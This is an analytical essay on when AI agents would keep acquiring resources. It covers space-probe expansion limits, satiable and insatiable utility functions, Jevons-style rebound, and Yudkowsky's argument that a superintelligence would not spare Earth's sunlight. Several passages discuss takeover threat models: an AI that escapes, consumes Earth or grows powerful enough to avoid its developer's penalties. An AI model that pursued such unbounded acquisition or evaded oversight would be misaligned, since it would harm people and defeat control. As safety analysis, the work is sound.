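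Actual growth would be less regular, because matter is unevenly spread. Bostrom expects the rate of acquisition to rise roughly with the square of time where matter is distributed fairly evenly, but only in proportion to time while the probes fill the flat disc of the Milky Way. The rate would jump when they reached new galaxies. Eventually the accelerating expansion of the universe would reduce it to zero.

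Armstrong and Sandberg estimate what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. They imagine taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors that captures a third of the Sun's output and powers the launches. Each probe carries a machine that can copy itself, and most designs include a rocket for slowing down on arrival. They assume that the machine weighs 30 grams, but they also run the calculation for a much more conservative 500-tonne design. The launch times below assume that all of the swarm's power goes into the project.

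| Speed, as a share of light speed | Rocket | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram machines | Launch time, 500-tonne machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nuclear fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | nuclear fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | antimatter | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

A probe needs hardly any more energy to reach a far galaxy than a near one, since it coasts most of the way. At a given speed, the returns from sending probes further are therefore nearly constant until they drop to zero at the edge of the reachable region. If nobody resists and the agent does not discount future gains, it has no reason to stop before that edge.

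Extra speed takes much more resources than extra distance. A fission-powered probe must weigh about 31 tonnes at launch to bring a 30-gram machine to a halt from 50% of light speed. It must weigh about 32 million tonnes to do so from 80%, and more than Jupiter from 99%. With an antimatter rocket, the launch mass for 99% falls to 3.2 kilograms.

Even with perfect technology, there would be a trade-off between the number of probes and their speed. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considers a civilisation that can turn matter entirely into energy and must divide a fixed stock between building probes and powering them. If it builds probes from a fraction f of the stock, they can reach √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Using 60% of the stock for probes leaves enough energy to reach 80% of light speed. To reach 96%, the civilisation could use only 28% for probes, which would give it fewer than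 half as many.

Probes also slow down relative to the galaxies around them as space expands, so regaining speed along the way can be worthwhile. A probe that starts at half the speed of light and then coasts can cover about 1.24 billion parsecs (a parsec is roughly 3.3 light years). Sandberg reports that stopping every billion years to relaunch using local resources would extend this to 2.31 billion parsecs. By the cube rule, this would increase the reachable volume more than sixfold.

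All these figures depend on technology that nobody has built. Armstrong and Sandberg think their most vulnerable assumptions are those about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust. At 99% of light speed, a collision with a large grain of dust would destroy a probe, so they allow 40 probes for each galaxy. Their formula gives about 31 probes for the longest journeys, but this number grows exponentially with dust density. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, the number would rise to about 700 trillion.

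The reachable region has an edge because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Ord calculates that light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. He estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within this limit, less than 5% of those that astronomers can observe. (Armstrong and Sandberg's lower figures count only bright galaxies.) According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond this limit.

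The number of galaxies within reach shrinks slowly. Ord finds that a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of them, and a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would remain. A year's delay would therefore be worthwhile if it improved the probes' speed or chance of success by one part in five billion. A patient agent without rivals would have little reason to hurry, although Omohundro expected agents to want resources early.

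Ord bases these limits on the standard model of cosmology and warns that some evidence casts doubt on it. If the universe's expansion did not keep accelerating, there might be no such edge, although the speed of light would still rule out lasting exponential growth.

Some agents, such as one that cares only about its home planet, would have reason to stop much sooner. Bostrom thought even this agent might keep expanding, but Olson replies that a colony is useless to it if the colony can never send anything back. Suppose probes travel at a fraction v of the speed of light to a distance R, and a signal then returns at light speed. By Olson's calculation, the signal arrives only if R/v + R is no more than about 16.6 billion light years. For probes close to the speed of light, this allows a distance of about 8.3 billion light years, half as far as the probes could go. Seven eighths of the volume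 they could settle would be worthless to the agent, so Olson expects it to stop at that distance. If the agent wanted material instead of information, and the cargo travelled no faster than the probes, it could use at most an eighth of the volume, whatever the probes' speed.

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) sets an even tighter limit for civilisations that value staying in contact, because they would gain little from expanding beyond the largest cluster of galaxies that gravity could hold together. The paperclip agent values a paperclip equally wherever it is, so it has a reason to settle galaxies it will never hear from.

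## When greater efficiency raises the demand for resources, and when it lowers it

Better technology can let an agent make more paperclips from each tonne of steel, and this may give it a reason to acquire more steel, less, or the same amount. Omohundro expects capable agents to have a drive to use resources efficiently as well as a drive to acquire them, but greater efficiency does not always make acquisition more attractive. An agent that uses steel gains from wasting less of it, whatever its goal. How much steel it should then acquire depends on how quickly the value of each additional paperclip falls and on what the steel costs.

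### Balancing one use against another

Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", an agent should divide its resources so that one more unit would add the same expected utility wherever the agent put it. If an extra unit would add more in one subsystem than in the others, the agent does better by shifting resources to that subsystem. He applies the principle to computing power, sense organs and the effort of proving theorems. Omohundro (2007) had already claimed that self-improving AI systems would come to divide their resources by a universal principle.

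Suppose two workshops share 100 units of electricity, and each makes 10√x paperclips from x units. The agent gives each workshop 50 units. If an improvement doubles what the first workshop makes from any amount of electricity, the agent gives that workshop 80 units and the other 20.

Making a workshop more efficient can also reduce the electricity it gets. Suppose instead that one workshop draws the wire and the other bends it, and that each step takes one unit of electricity per paperclip. With 90 units, the agent gives 45 to each workshop and makes 45 paperclips. If bending then takes only half a unit, the agent makes 60 paperclips, with 60 units going to drawing and 30 to bending. The bending workshop gets a third less electricity than before because extra bending is useless without extra wire.

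If mining counts as one of the agent's activities, the same principle determines how much it should acquire. It should keep mining until the utility gained from another tonne of steel equals the utility lost by mining it.

### How much steel to acquire

Take an agent that wants paperclips but also dislikes the noise of mining, so that each tonne of steel costs it k units of utility. It makes A paperclips from each tonne and holds R tonnes, so it has AR paperclips. Each further paperclip adds less utility than the last. When the agent has Q paperclips, one more adds Q^(−g), where g measures how fast marginal utility falls. Another tonne of steel therefore adds A × (AR)^(−g), and the agent should stop when this equals k:

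R = (A^(1 − g) / k)^(1/g).

Here A measures how efficiently the agent uses resources, and a lower k means it acquires them more efficiently. The table shows what happens to four agents that each start with 100 tonnes of steel and 10,000 paperclips. The last agent has a capped goal, which is to fill an order for exactly 10,000 paperclips.

| Agent | Steel if each tonne yields twice as much | Steel if each tonne costs half as much | Paperclips after either change |
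|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | 200 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 40,000 |
| g = 1 | 100 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 20,000 |
| g = 2 | 71 tonnes | 141 tonnes | about 14,100 |
| Capped goal | 50 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 10,000 |

Doubling the yield has two opposing effects. Each tonne of steel makes twice as many paperclips, but the agent has more paperclips, so an additional one is worth less to it. With g = 1, an additional paperclip is worth half as much, so the value of another tonne of steel doesn't change. With g = 2, an additional paperclip is worth a quarter as much, so another tonne is worth half what it was, and the agent cuts its stock by about 29%. With g = 0.5, an additional paperclip keeps about 71% of its value, so another tonne is worth more, and the agent doubles its stock.

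Doubling the yield never cuts the stock by more than half, however large g is. A larger cut would leave the agent with fewer paperclips than before, even though each one would take half the resources to make.

Making steel cheaper to acquire has no such opposing effect. It raises the best stock for every value of g, although an agent whose order is already complete has no use for cheaper steel.

If every paperclip is worth the same to the agent, g is 0, and another tonne of steel always adds A and costs k. The agent therefore takes all the steel it can get if A is larger than k, and none if A is smaller. An improvement in efficiency changes how much steel it acquires only if it raises A from below k to above k. If A is already twice k, doubling A makes the agent better off but doesn't lead it to acquire more steel.

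Even a capped goal has a threshold of this kind. If filling the whole order adds 80 units of utility and each tonne of steel used subtracts 1, the agent won't use 100 tonnes to fill it. If the yield doubles, the order takes only 50 tonnes, so the agent fills it and its steel use rises from zero to 50 tonnes.

Improving efficiency also takes effort, and Bostrom points out that this includes learning to use the new technology and fitting it in with the old. For an agent that only counts paperclips, research that sacrifices 1,000 paperclips to raise output by 1% is worthwhile only if the agent would otherwise make more than 100,000. It therefore has more reason to do research when it has more steel. The agent with g = 2 differs if the drawback of research is noise. The more steel it has, the less noise it would put up with for the same 1%, because the extra paperclips add less utility when it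 already has many.

### When the gain cancels out

An agent that cares only about paperclips ignores noise and counts only the paperclips it gives up by using steel for something else. In the earlier example with diminishing returns, each factory ran for ten years and used up material that could have become 50 tonnes of paperclips, and the best number of factories was 100. Suppose a new method doubles the yield of every factory. If the agent could have turned the building material into paperclips only by the old method, it still gives up 50 tonnes per factory, and the best number rises to 400. If the new method would have doubled the yield of that material too, the agent gives up 100 tonnes per factory, and the best number is still 100. Its net gain then doubles from 5,000 tonnes to 10,000, but it has no reason to build an extra factory.

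In general, suppose that R units of resources yield A × h(R) paperclips and that acquiring them uses up material for A × c(R). The agent then maximises

A × [h(R) − c(R)],

and the best R is the same whatever A is. This is true for every value of g as long as the agent prefers more paperclips and faces no uncertainty. The discount factor dropped out of Bostrom's argument about space probes in the same way. A factory that would make 150 paperclips from material worth 200 is a bad investment, and a method that turns these figures into 300 and 400 does not make it a good one.

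Whether better technology favours expansion therefore depends on where the agent can apply it. A method that works only in new factories gives the agent a reason to build them, while one that works equally well on everything the agent owns makes it richer without changing how many factories it should have.

### Jevons and the coal supply

The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that using coal more economically would increase Britain's consumption of it. Economists now call this effect the *Jevons paradox*. He was responding to the common argument that Britain could make up for failing supplies of coal by burning it more efficiently, which he called "wholly a confusion of ideas".

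Jevons used blast furnaces to explain how greater efficiency could increase coal consumption. If furnaces need less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron falls, customers buy more of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the old ones save. Jevons admitted that this might not always happen within a single industry, but he expected the growth of one industry to stimulate others that also burned coal.

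Jevons's history of the steam engine includes a case like the order that was too expensive to fill. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive for general use, so hardly any coal was burned in such engines. In less than a century, later engineers made engines at least ten times as efficient, and he credits the resulting cheap power with draining mines, supplying towns with water and driving machinery.

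His most striking figures come from Scotland, where ironmakers cut the coal they used per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, and total coal consumption then rose tenfold. If both figures refer to the same furnaces, iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. But railways and a growing population would have increased demand for iron anyway, so the figures don't show how much of the growth came from saving coal.

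Jevons did not apply his argument to domestic fires, which burned about a third of the country's coal. He thought most of the coal saved there would be left for later generations, though he was thinking partly of people who saved it by giving up the comfort of a good fire.

The formula for the agent's stock of steel implies a similar condition. Doubling the yield halves the steel needed per paperclip, so the agent needs more steel only if it more than doubles its output, which happens when g is below 1. In Jevons's case, coal use rises only if iron sales grow by a larger factor than coal per ton falls. This is harder because coal is only part of the cost of iron, so halving the coal per ton does not halve the price.

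### How large the rebound is

Economists measure this effect by comparing the energy an improvement saves with what it would save if nobody changed their behaviour. If it should cut energy use by 10% but cuts it by only 4%, the *rebound* is 60%. At a rebound of 100% the improvement saves nothing, and above 100% energy use rises, which economists call *backfire*. For the agents in the table, doubling the yield would halve the use of steel if their behaviour didn't change. The rebound is 0% for the agent with the capped goal, 41% for g = 2, 100% for g = 1 and 300% for g = 0.5.

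The easiest part to measure is the *direct* rebound, such as the extra driving people do when their cars need less fuel. *The rebound effect in road transport*, a meta-analysis of 76 studies, estimates this rebound at about 12% in the short run and 32% in the long run. Drivers may also spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make, which is an *indirect* rebound. If many people buy efficient cars, the price of petrol may fall and encourage everyone to use more, which is a *macroeconomic* rebound.

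*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies that estimated the combined effect. Twenty-one used computable general equilibrium models, which simulate how producers and consumers respond to one another through prices. Researchers run such a model with and without an efficiency improvement and compare the energy use. The average rebound in these studies was 58% of the expected energy savings. The other 12 studies, which used methods such as statistical analysis of historical data, averaged 71%. Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings.

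The individual estimates vary enormously. In a model of Italy, the result ranged from 5% to 210% depending on the assumptions. One statistical study produced figures for single countries between −2,716% and 636%, a range that Brockway and colleagues call rather implausible. The results depend heavily on how easily producers can substitute energy for other inputs, which economists don't know with any precision. Most of the simulations also assume that the efficiency improvement costs nothing.

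Two of the simulations show how much the rebound depends on the surrounding market. Both made all the producers in an economy 5% more energy-efficient. The rebound was about 30% for the United Kingdom but over 130% for Scotland. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the difference to exports, because Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, while the United Kingdom as a whole sells little abroad.

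More recent work has not settled the matter. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, used a statistical model of American energy use, economic activity and energy prices whose relationships could change over time. He estimated a rebound close to 100%, with the savings disappearing within about three years. His method, which builds on two earlier studies with similar results, infers efficiency improvements from changes in energy use that the other variables in the model cannot explain. This seems a weakness, because a temporary dip in energy use with another cause, such as a mild winter, would also fade and could be mistaken for an efficiency gain lost to rebound.

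For industry, DESNZ's *Industrial Energy and Resource Efficiency Rebound Effects* (2026), a review for the British energy department, found 17 relevant studies of energy efficiency. Their estimates depended mainly on the method:

| Method | Estimated rebound |
|---|---|
| General equilibrium models | 18% to 134% |
| Macroeconometric models, which simulate an economy with relationships estimated from past data | 1% to 25% |
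| Direct statistical analysis | 20% to over 200% |

The same review also covered savings of materials, which are closer to the paperclip agent's steel, though the evidence there is thinner. Studies of single firms or sectors often gave estimates of around 10% for industries such as cement and steel, while studies of whole economies gave estimates of up to 77% in sectors such as car making, where demand responds strongly to price.

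Brockway and colleagues argue that the models behind many global energy forecasts leave out much of the rebound and may therefore underestimate future demand. The International Energy Agency, whose scenarios they examined, told Utility Dive, a trade news site, that its analysis already includes rebound and that rebound isn't necessarily bad. Whether rebound is bad is a separate question from how much it raises demand. A family that responds to better insulation by keeping its house warmer has gained something, even if it burns as much gas as before.

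### From economies to a single agent

The evidence gives good reason to doubt that a resource saved in one use will stay unused. Jevons likewise thought people saved coal from one use only to employ it in others. But we can't predict from these estimates whether a particular agent will want more resources, because much of the rebound in an economy comes from people who didn't adopt the improvement.

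According to *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* (2024), a driver whose new car is twice as efficient may well halve her petrol use, even if greater efficiency raises petrol use across society as a whole. In *Energy Efficiency and Local Macro Rebound Effects*, Munyehirwe, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2025) looked for effects on other people in Rwanda, where a pilot project subsidised efficient cookstoves in randomly chosen villages. If the households with new stoves buy less fuel, its price in the village market may fall, and their neighbours may burn more. The size and shape of the response depended on local conditions.

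An agent that owns every factory and uses all the paperclips itself has no customers waiting for a lower price and no competitors with capital to invest. Whether it wants more steel after an improvement depends on its own goal and costs, so a national rebound of 100% doesn't show that a typical agent has a g of 1. The national figure combines the choices of millions of people, some of whom have all the heating they want while others have just become able to afford it. An agent that sells paperclips for money is more like the ironmakers, because lower costs may bring it more customers even if its own desire for money levels off.

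### When acquisition becomes cheap

Nearly all of this evidence is about using resources more efficiently. Bostrom's case for expansion relies heavily on acquiring them more efficiently, because he expects the cost of obtaining resources in space to "decline radically" as technology matures.

Mature technology would presumably also let the agent make more paperclips from each tonne of steel. If the yield per tonne rises by a factor of a and the cost of a tonne falls by a factor of b, the noise-averse agent acquires more steel when b is larger than a^(g − 1). With g = 2, the cost must fall by a larger factor than the yield rises. If each tonne yields 100 times as many paperclips and costs a ten-thousandth as much, the agent multiplies its stock of steel by ten. If the yield rises by the same amount but the cost falls only to a tenth, the agent cuts its stock by about two thirds. When g is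 1 or less, any fall in the cost is enough to make the agent acquire more steel.

With a self-reproducing probe, however, the agent uses its own resources only once, for the launch, rather than for each tonne it acquires. It must compare the utility it loses by launching with the utility of everything the probe will ever bring in. For g = 2, an agent that already has Q paperclips can gain at most 1/Q in utility from all further paperclips, however many galaxies the probe reaches, so it should not launch if it would lose more than that. Better factories at home make Q larger and so lower the maximum loss the agent would accept, while better probes reduce the loss itself. If g is 1 or less, the possible gain has no ceiling, and enough extra paperclips would justify any loss from launching, provided that the probe could reach enough material to make them.

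## Goals whose value levels off

An agent can value its tenth factory less than its first and still want an eleventh. How soon it stops acquiring resources depends on how its utility levels off and on what it must give up to get each further unit. Five utility functions of R, the number of resource units an agent holds, show the differences. An agent with utility R values every unit equally. If its utility is √R or ln R (the natural logarithm of R), each unit adds less than the one before, but utility has no upper limit. If its utility is 1 − e^(−R/100), utility approaches 1 without reaching it, and is 0.63 at 100 units and 0.99995 at 1,000. An agent with utility min(R, 100)/100 has a capped goal, so it gains 0.01 from each of its first 100 units and nothing from any more.

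Suppose that acquiring a unit also lowers each agent's utility by 0.001, perhaps because the agent dislikes the noise of mining. Each agent should then stop when the next unit would add less utility than that. The table also shows where each would stop if this loss were a thousand times smaller.

| Utility of R units | Stops at, if a unit costs 0.001 | Stops at, if a unit costs 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
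| R | never | never |
| √R | 250,000 units | 250 billion units |
| ln R | 1,000 units | 1 million units |
| 1 − e^(−R/100) | about 230 units | about 921 units |
| min(R, 100)/100 | 100 units | 100 units |

The agent with utility ln R, for example, gains about 1/R from its next unit, and this equals 0.001 when it has 1,000 units.

The numbers in different rows cannot be meaningfully compared, because utility scales are arbitrary. If the second agent scored its holdings by 10√R instead of √R, it would make the same choices between amounts of resources and between gambles over them. But a cost of 0.001 would matter only a tenth as much, and the agent would stop at 25 million units instead of 250,000. Even the "never" in the top row depends on the scale, since an agent that gained only 0.0005 from every unit would acquire nothing at the higher cost.

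The agents can be compared by how they respond when resources become cheaper. The thousandfold fall in cost multiplies the √R agent's stock by a million and the ln R agent's by a thousand. The agent with the ceiling only quadruples its stock, because each tenfold fall in cost adds another 230 units. The cost would have to fall to about 4 × 10^−46 before that agent wanted 10,000 units.

A ceiling does not always weaken the response this much. The agent with g = 2, which acquired less steel when its factories became more efficient, also has a ceiling but approaches it more slowly. A thousandfold fall in cost would multiply its stock by about 32. Still, any ceiling limits how much an agent will acquire at a given cost. An agent whose utility runs from 0 to 1 will never accept total costs above 1, so it will acquire at most 1,000 units at a cost of 0.001 each, or a million at a thousandth of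 that cost.

If the first four agents can acquire resources without giving anything up, they never stop acquiring them. Diminishing marginal utility reduces what an agent will give up for more resources, but it is never a reason to turn down resources the agent can get without giving anything up.

The capped agent gains nothing from a 101st unit, but it does not object to having one. It is in the same position as the Bit Universe agent whose home was already in order. If the capped agent is certain that it has reached the cap, any disadvantage to acquiring more, however small, is enough to make it stop. An agent would object to the extra unit itself only if its utility function fell after some point. For example, an agent that wanted exactly 100 units, and disliked every unit of deviation from that number, would throw the 101st away.

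### Satiable and insatiable values

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) calls values "resource-satiable" if a limited amount of resources can satisfy them. His most artificial example is an AI whose goal is to have at least one "cookie", which could be a particular one-megabyte data file, in each Hubble volume (a region of space roughly 14 billion light years in radius). A superintelligence could make a cookie with very few resources, and a second copy in the same region would not satisfy the goal any further.

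Bostrom contrasts this with hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. He counts this view as insatiable because one more happy mind adds the same value whether 10 or 10 billion already exist. A perfectly benevolent agent with this goal would have as much use for another galaxy as the paperclip agent would, so an insatiable goal need not be foolish or selfish.

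Bostrom thinks some human values are highly resource-satiable, meaning that extra resources soon add little. If so, he argues, a powerful agent that cared about people only slightly could satisfy much of what they want with a tiny share of its resources.

A value can be satiable in this loose sense even if there is no point at which more resources stop adding utility. An agent with utility 1 − e^(−R/100) is very nearly satisfied with 1,000 units and would lose very little by having no more. But each extra unit still adds some utility, so if resources are free, the agent may still leave none for others.

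### One open-ended goal among many

Few agents want only one thing, and a single open-ended goal is enough to make a whole collection of goals insatiable. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), illustrates this with oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile it. If the same people also want to make the world better, and keep finding easy ways to do so, they will always have a use for more resources, even when they have enough air.

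Suppose an agent adds a very weak open-ended goal to the capped one:

min(R, 100)/100 + R/1,000,000.

Each of the first 100 units adds slightly more than 0.01, almost all of it from the capped goal. Each later unit adds one millionth. If resources are free, the agent takes everything it can reach, even though the open-ended goal is only a ten-thousandth as strong as the capped one.

At a cost of 0.001 per unit, or even two millionths, the agent stops at 100 units because the weak goal can't make up for the noise. At exactly one millionth it is indifferent to continuing, and at half a millionth it never stops. No cost makes it settle at an intermediate amount, such as 5,000 units. A modest improvement in mining could therefore turn an agent that had always been content with 100 units into one that never stops acquiring more.

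While resources were hard to get, this agent would have behaved exactly like one with only a capped goal. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about unambitious people in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). If someone seems to have no wish to change the world but has never had an easy way to do it, we can't tell from his past behaviour what he would do with one.

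Whether a drawback can outweigh a weak goal depends on what the agent has to give up. The agent had reason to accept silence and 100 units because its dislike of noise outweighed the weak goal. But if it gives up only spare resources, the weakness of the goal makes no difference. Suppose the agent has 1,000 units, and a mine would use up 200 of them and yield 1,000. Its capped goal is already full, so the 200 units are worth only 0.0002 to it, while the 1,000 are worth 0.001. It therefore digs the mine, as an agent that cared only about R would. The capped goal still comes first if resources run short, but it doesn't affect what the agent does with its surplus.

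The weak goal may also level off. If it adds (ln R)/1,000,000 to the agent's utility instead of R/1,000,000, the agent still takes everything when acquiring resources has no downside. But if acquiring each unit of resources subtracts one ten-billionth of a unit of utility, the agent stops at 10,000 units, while the original agent would never stop. An open-ended goal therefore always outweighs a collection of capped ones when acquiring resources has no downside, but may eventually fail to justify acquiring more when there is one.

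Yudkowsky thinks that an AI trained by trial and error would probably end up with a utility function in "a hundred pieces". He expects at least one piece to involve something that the AI "can always do a little better by expending one more erg of energy" (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule). He says this is enough to make the AI want to build a *Dyson sphere*, a set of collectors that surrounds the Sun and captures all its light. That claim is too strong, because the AI might dislike something about building the sphere more than it valued the extra energy. The claim would hold if the only drawback for the AI was the energy used in building the sphere, and the sphere returned more energy than that.

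The number of goals matters. If each goal independently had a 99% chance of being satiable, an agent with 100 goals would have only a 37% chance of being satiable overall. But an agent's goals may share a limit. For example, an AI that learned all its goals from short tasks might care only about the task at hand, and then a long list of goals would be no more dangerous than a short one. Yudkowsky doubts that such limits would arise by default, because he thinks a utility function that covers everything the AI knows about is simpler than one with an extra part that restricts it. He offers no proof and says he includes the remark with some hesitation.

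In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the argument about adding goals together as a simplification. Their underlying reason is that pushing the world in some direction takes simpler and more stable planning than pushing it just far enough. This is a claim about which minds are likely to exist. The arithmetic above is more certain but less informative, because it leaves open how often a capped goal comes with an open-ended one.

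The same reasoning applies to a group of agents. Yudkowsky notes that some people stop working after earning a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep going. He expects that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would regard it as a failure and build another. Nine agents that each stop at 100 units don't protect the remaining resources from a tenth agent that never stops, unless they are willing and able to restrain it.

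Even so, satisfying the capped goals can be useful. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when they take little to satisfy. It argues that refusing would needlessly turn a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. The conditions include that the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously and that satisfying it wouldn't make it much less useful. In the worked example, a developer who hands over 100 units removes the agent's strongest motive for taking resources. The remaining motive is worth a millionth per unit, so a small penalty would outweigh it. This helps as long as the developer can impose such a penalty, but an agent powerful enough to avoid it would still want the rest.

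A cap may also be too high to help anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI content with one galaxy might still use up the planet where it started. It might also see people as a threat, because they could build a rival AI.

### The sunlight that reaches Earth

In his essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky replies to some people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. He supposes that a superintelligence has built a Dyson sphere, and he works out what it would lose by leaving a gap to let sunlight reach Earth.

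Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius r of about 6,400 kilometres, at a distance d of about 150 million kilometres. Its share of the light is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius d:

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10.

This is one part in 2.2 billion, and it matches the figure that Yudkowsky obtained from an AI model. (*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, also in the supplement, gives the same fraction but converts it to 0.0000045 percent, which is a hundred times too high.)

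Yudkowsky compares the superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, a businessman with a fortune of $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most people could easily spare enough sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but hardly anyone does.

The argument is sound for an agent that has no interest in Earth and has a use for every bit of light. Such an agent does slightly better without the gap, however much light there is elsewhere. Even the agent with the weak open-ended goal would close the gap if doing so took only a little surplus energy.

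The argument assumes that the agent is short of light. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm of solar collectors, for example, would capture only a third of the Sun's output. While an agent is still short of collectors, it can point the ones it has anywhere, so it loses nothing by letting sunlight reach Earth. An agent with an open-ended goal would eventually want that light too, unless it remained short of collectors.

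Leaving a gap for Earth would also take more than giving up the sunlight that passes through it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that collectors closer to the Sun than Earth have to orbit faster, so a gap would not follow Earth by itself. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which would cook the planet if nobody aimed it elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares think preserving Earth is probably possible but would require effort.

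The superintelligence would also start out on Earth, where it could use the oceans as coolant and turn material into probes, so sparing the planet might delay its expansion. Ord estimates that each year of delay puts about one in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach. A delay of just over two years would therefore lose a share of those galaxies equal to the share of the Sun's light that Earth receives. That loss is also small, but it would be in addition to the lost sunlight.

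A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food in fields would take far more, because crops store only a small part of the light that falls on them. Yudkowsky uses this figure to argue, against the people he is answering, that if someone could make an AI care about people, the AI could keep them alive on a fraction of Earth's sunlight, and the size of the solar system would hardly matter.

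### How much concern would be enough

All of this applies to an agent that doesn't care about Earth at all, and many critics doubt that a superintelligence would be so indifferent. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay estimates that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77. Another replies that Arnault gives to causes he chooses, so a particular stranger still shouldn't expect money from him. Others think humanity has a better claim than a stranger, because people already exist and build the AI. Several of these replies draw on Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has argued that superintelligences might care at least slightly about what happens to people.

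Even a very slight concern for Earth could be enough for an agent to spare its sunlight. Suppose the agent values the Sun's entire output at 1 and every part of it in proportion. Leaving a gap for Earth's light then means giving up 4.5 × 10^−10, plus whatever effort the gap requires. If the agent values Earth's survival at one millionth, it would give up more than 2,000 times as much light as Earth needs. If it values Earth's survival at one ten-billionth, it closes the gap despite caring about Earth. Soares describes a similar threshold in *But why would the AI kill us?* People still keep horses they no longer need because they like having them around. To keep people for the same reason, an AI would have to like having them around more than it liked whatever else it could make from the same material.

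Yudkowsky argues that Arnault's wealth explains very little about what he buys. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted one, but so could someone much poorer. Yudkowsky is right that wealth makes no difference to an agent that values each extra unit of resources equally, however many it already has. Wealth matters more if the agent's utility levels off. Suppose the Sun's output is 10,000 units and the agent's utility from R units is 1 − e^(−R/100). Giving up Earth's share would then lower its utility by only about 2 × 10^−51, so an extremely faint concern for Earth would be enough for the agent to leave Earth that share, though an agent with no concern at all would still take it.

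Designers could also combine goals in a way that keeps a modest one from losing its influence. In the examples above, the agent adds its goals together, so fully satisfying the capped goal is worth the same million units however many it owns. Bostrom suggests a formula that multiplies them instead. Leaving out a tiny extra term, it is

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂),

where U₁ is the possibly unbounded goal, and is not negative, U₂ is a goal that runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets how much U₂ matters. If γ is 0.1 and U₁ simply counts resources, the agent would give up about 9% of whatever it owns to take U₂ from 0 to 1. An agent with 10^11 galaxies would give up about 10^8 of them to raise U₂ by one percentage point. (Bostrom gives 10^9, which is ten times what his formula implies.) The agent would still acquire as many galaxies as it could, but U₂ would keep its claim to a share of them.

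In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI with millions or billions of preferences, including one for "free people getting what they want", and suppose that it devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources to that preference. Even a billionth would be more than the share at issue in the sunlight argument, since a billionth of the Sun's output is about twice what Earth receives.

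They still think the hope is probably an illusion, because the AI might care about people in the wrong way. It might grant every wish, and so destroy humanity the first time someone wished for it. It might count nematodes, the most numerous animals, as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences might also interfere. Even people who love nature might remove its agonising parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to alter them first.

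Yudkowsky and Soares offer these cases as illustrations rather than predictions, and don't show how likely any of them is. In most of them, an AI tries to work out what people want and gives it to them. A preference for leaving Earth as it is would require less interpretation, and the AI could satisfy it just by keeping the gap open.

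## Limited tasks and the search for certainty

An agent with a capped goal may keep going after it reaches the cap if it is unsure that it has reached it. The agent that wanted 100 units stopped at 100, but it knew for certain that it had them. An agent that is slightly unsure can keep trying to raise the probability that it has finished, and extra resources may help.

Bostrom's example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose its utility is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so that its expected utility equals its probability of success. It makes the paperclips, checks that all 32 meet the specification, and corrects any faults. Then it tests them again in case it made a mistake. Each further batch of tests raises the probability of success by less than the one before, but still raises it, so the agent keeps testing and keeps acquiring resources for more tests.

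Bostrom writes that the agent could seek unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so", and that it would keep testing as long as it had "no alternative action with a higher expected utility". The gains from testing shrink so fast that a tiny cost or risk can mean these conditions no longer hold.

### What another check is worth

Suppose the agent has made its paperclips and puts the chance of an error at one in a thousand. Each check, together with any repairs, cuts the remaining chance of error by 90%.

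| Checks completed | Chance of error left | Gain from the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00009 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 0.0000009 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000000009 |

After three checks, the agent could turn every galaxy within reach into testing equipment and still gain no more than one in a million.

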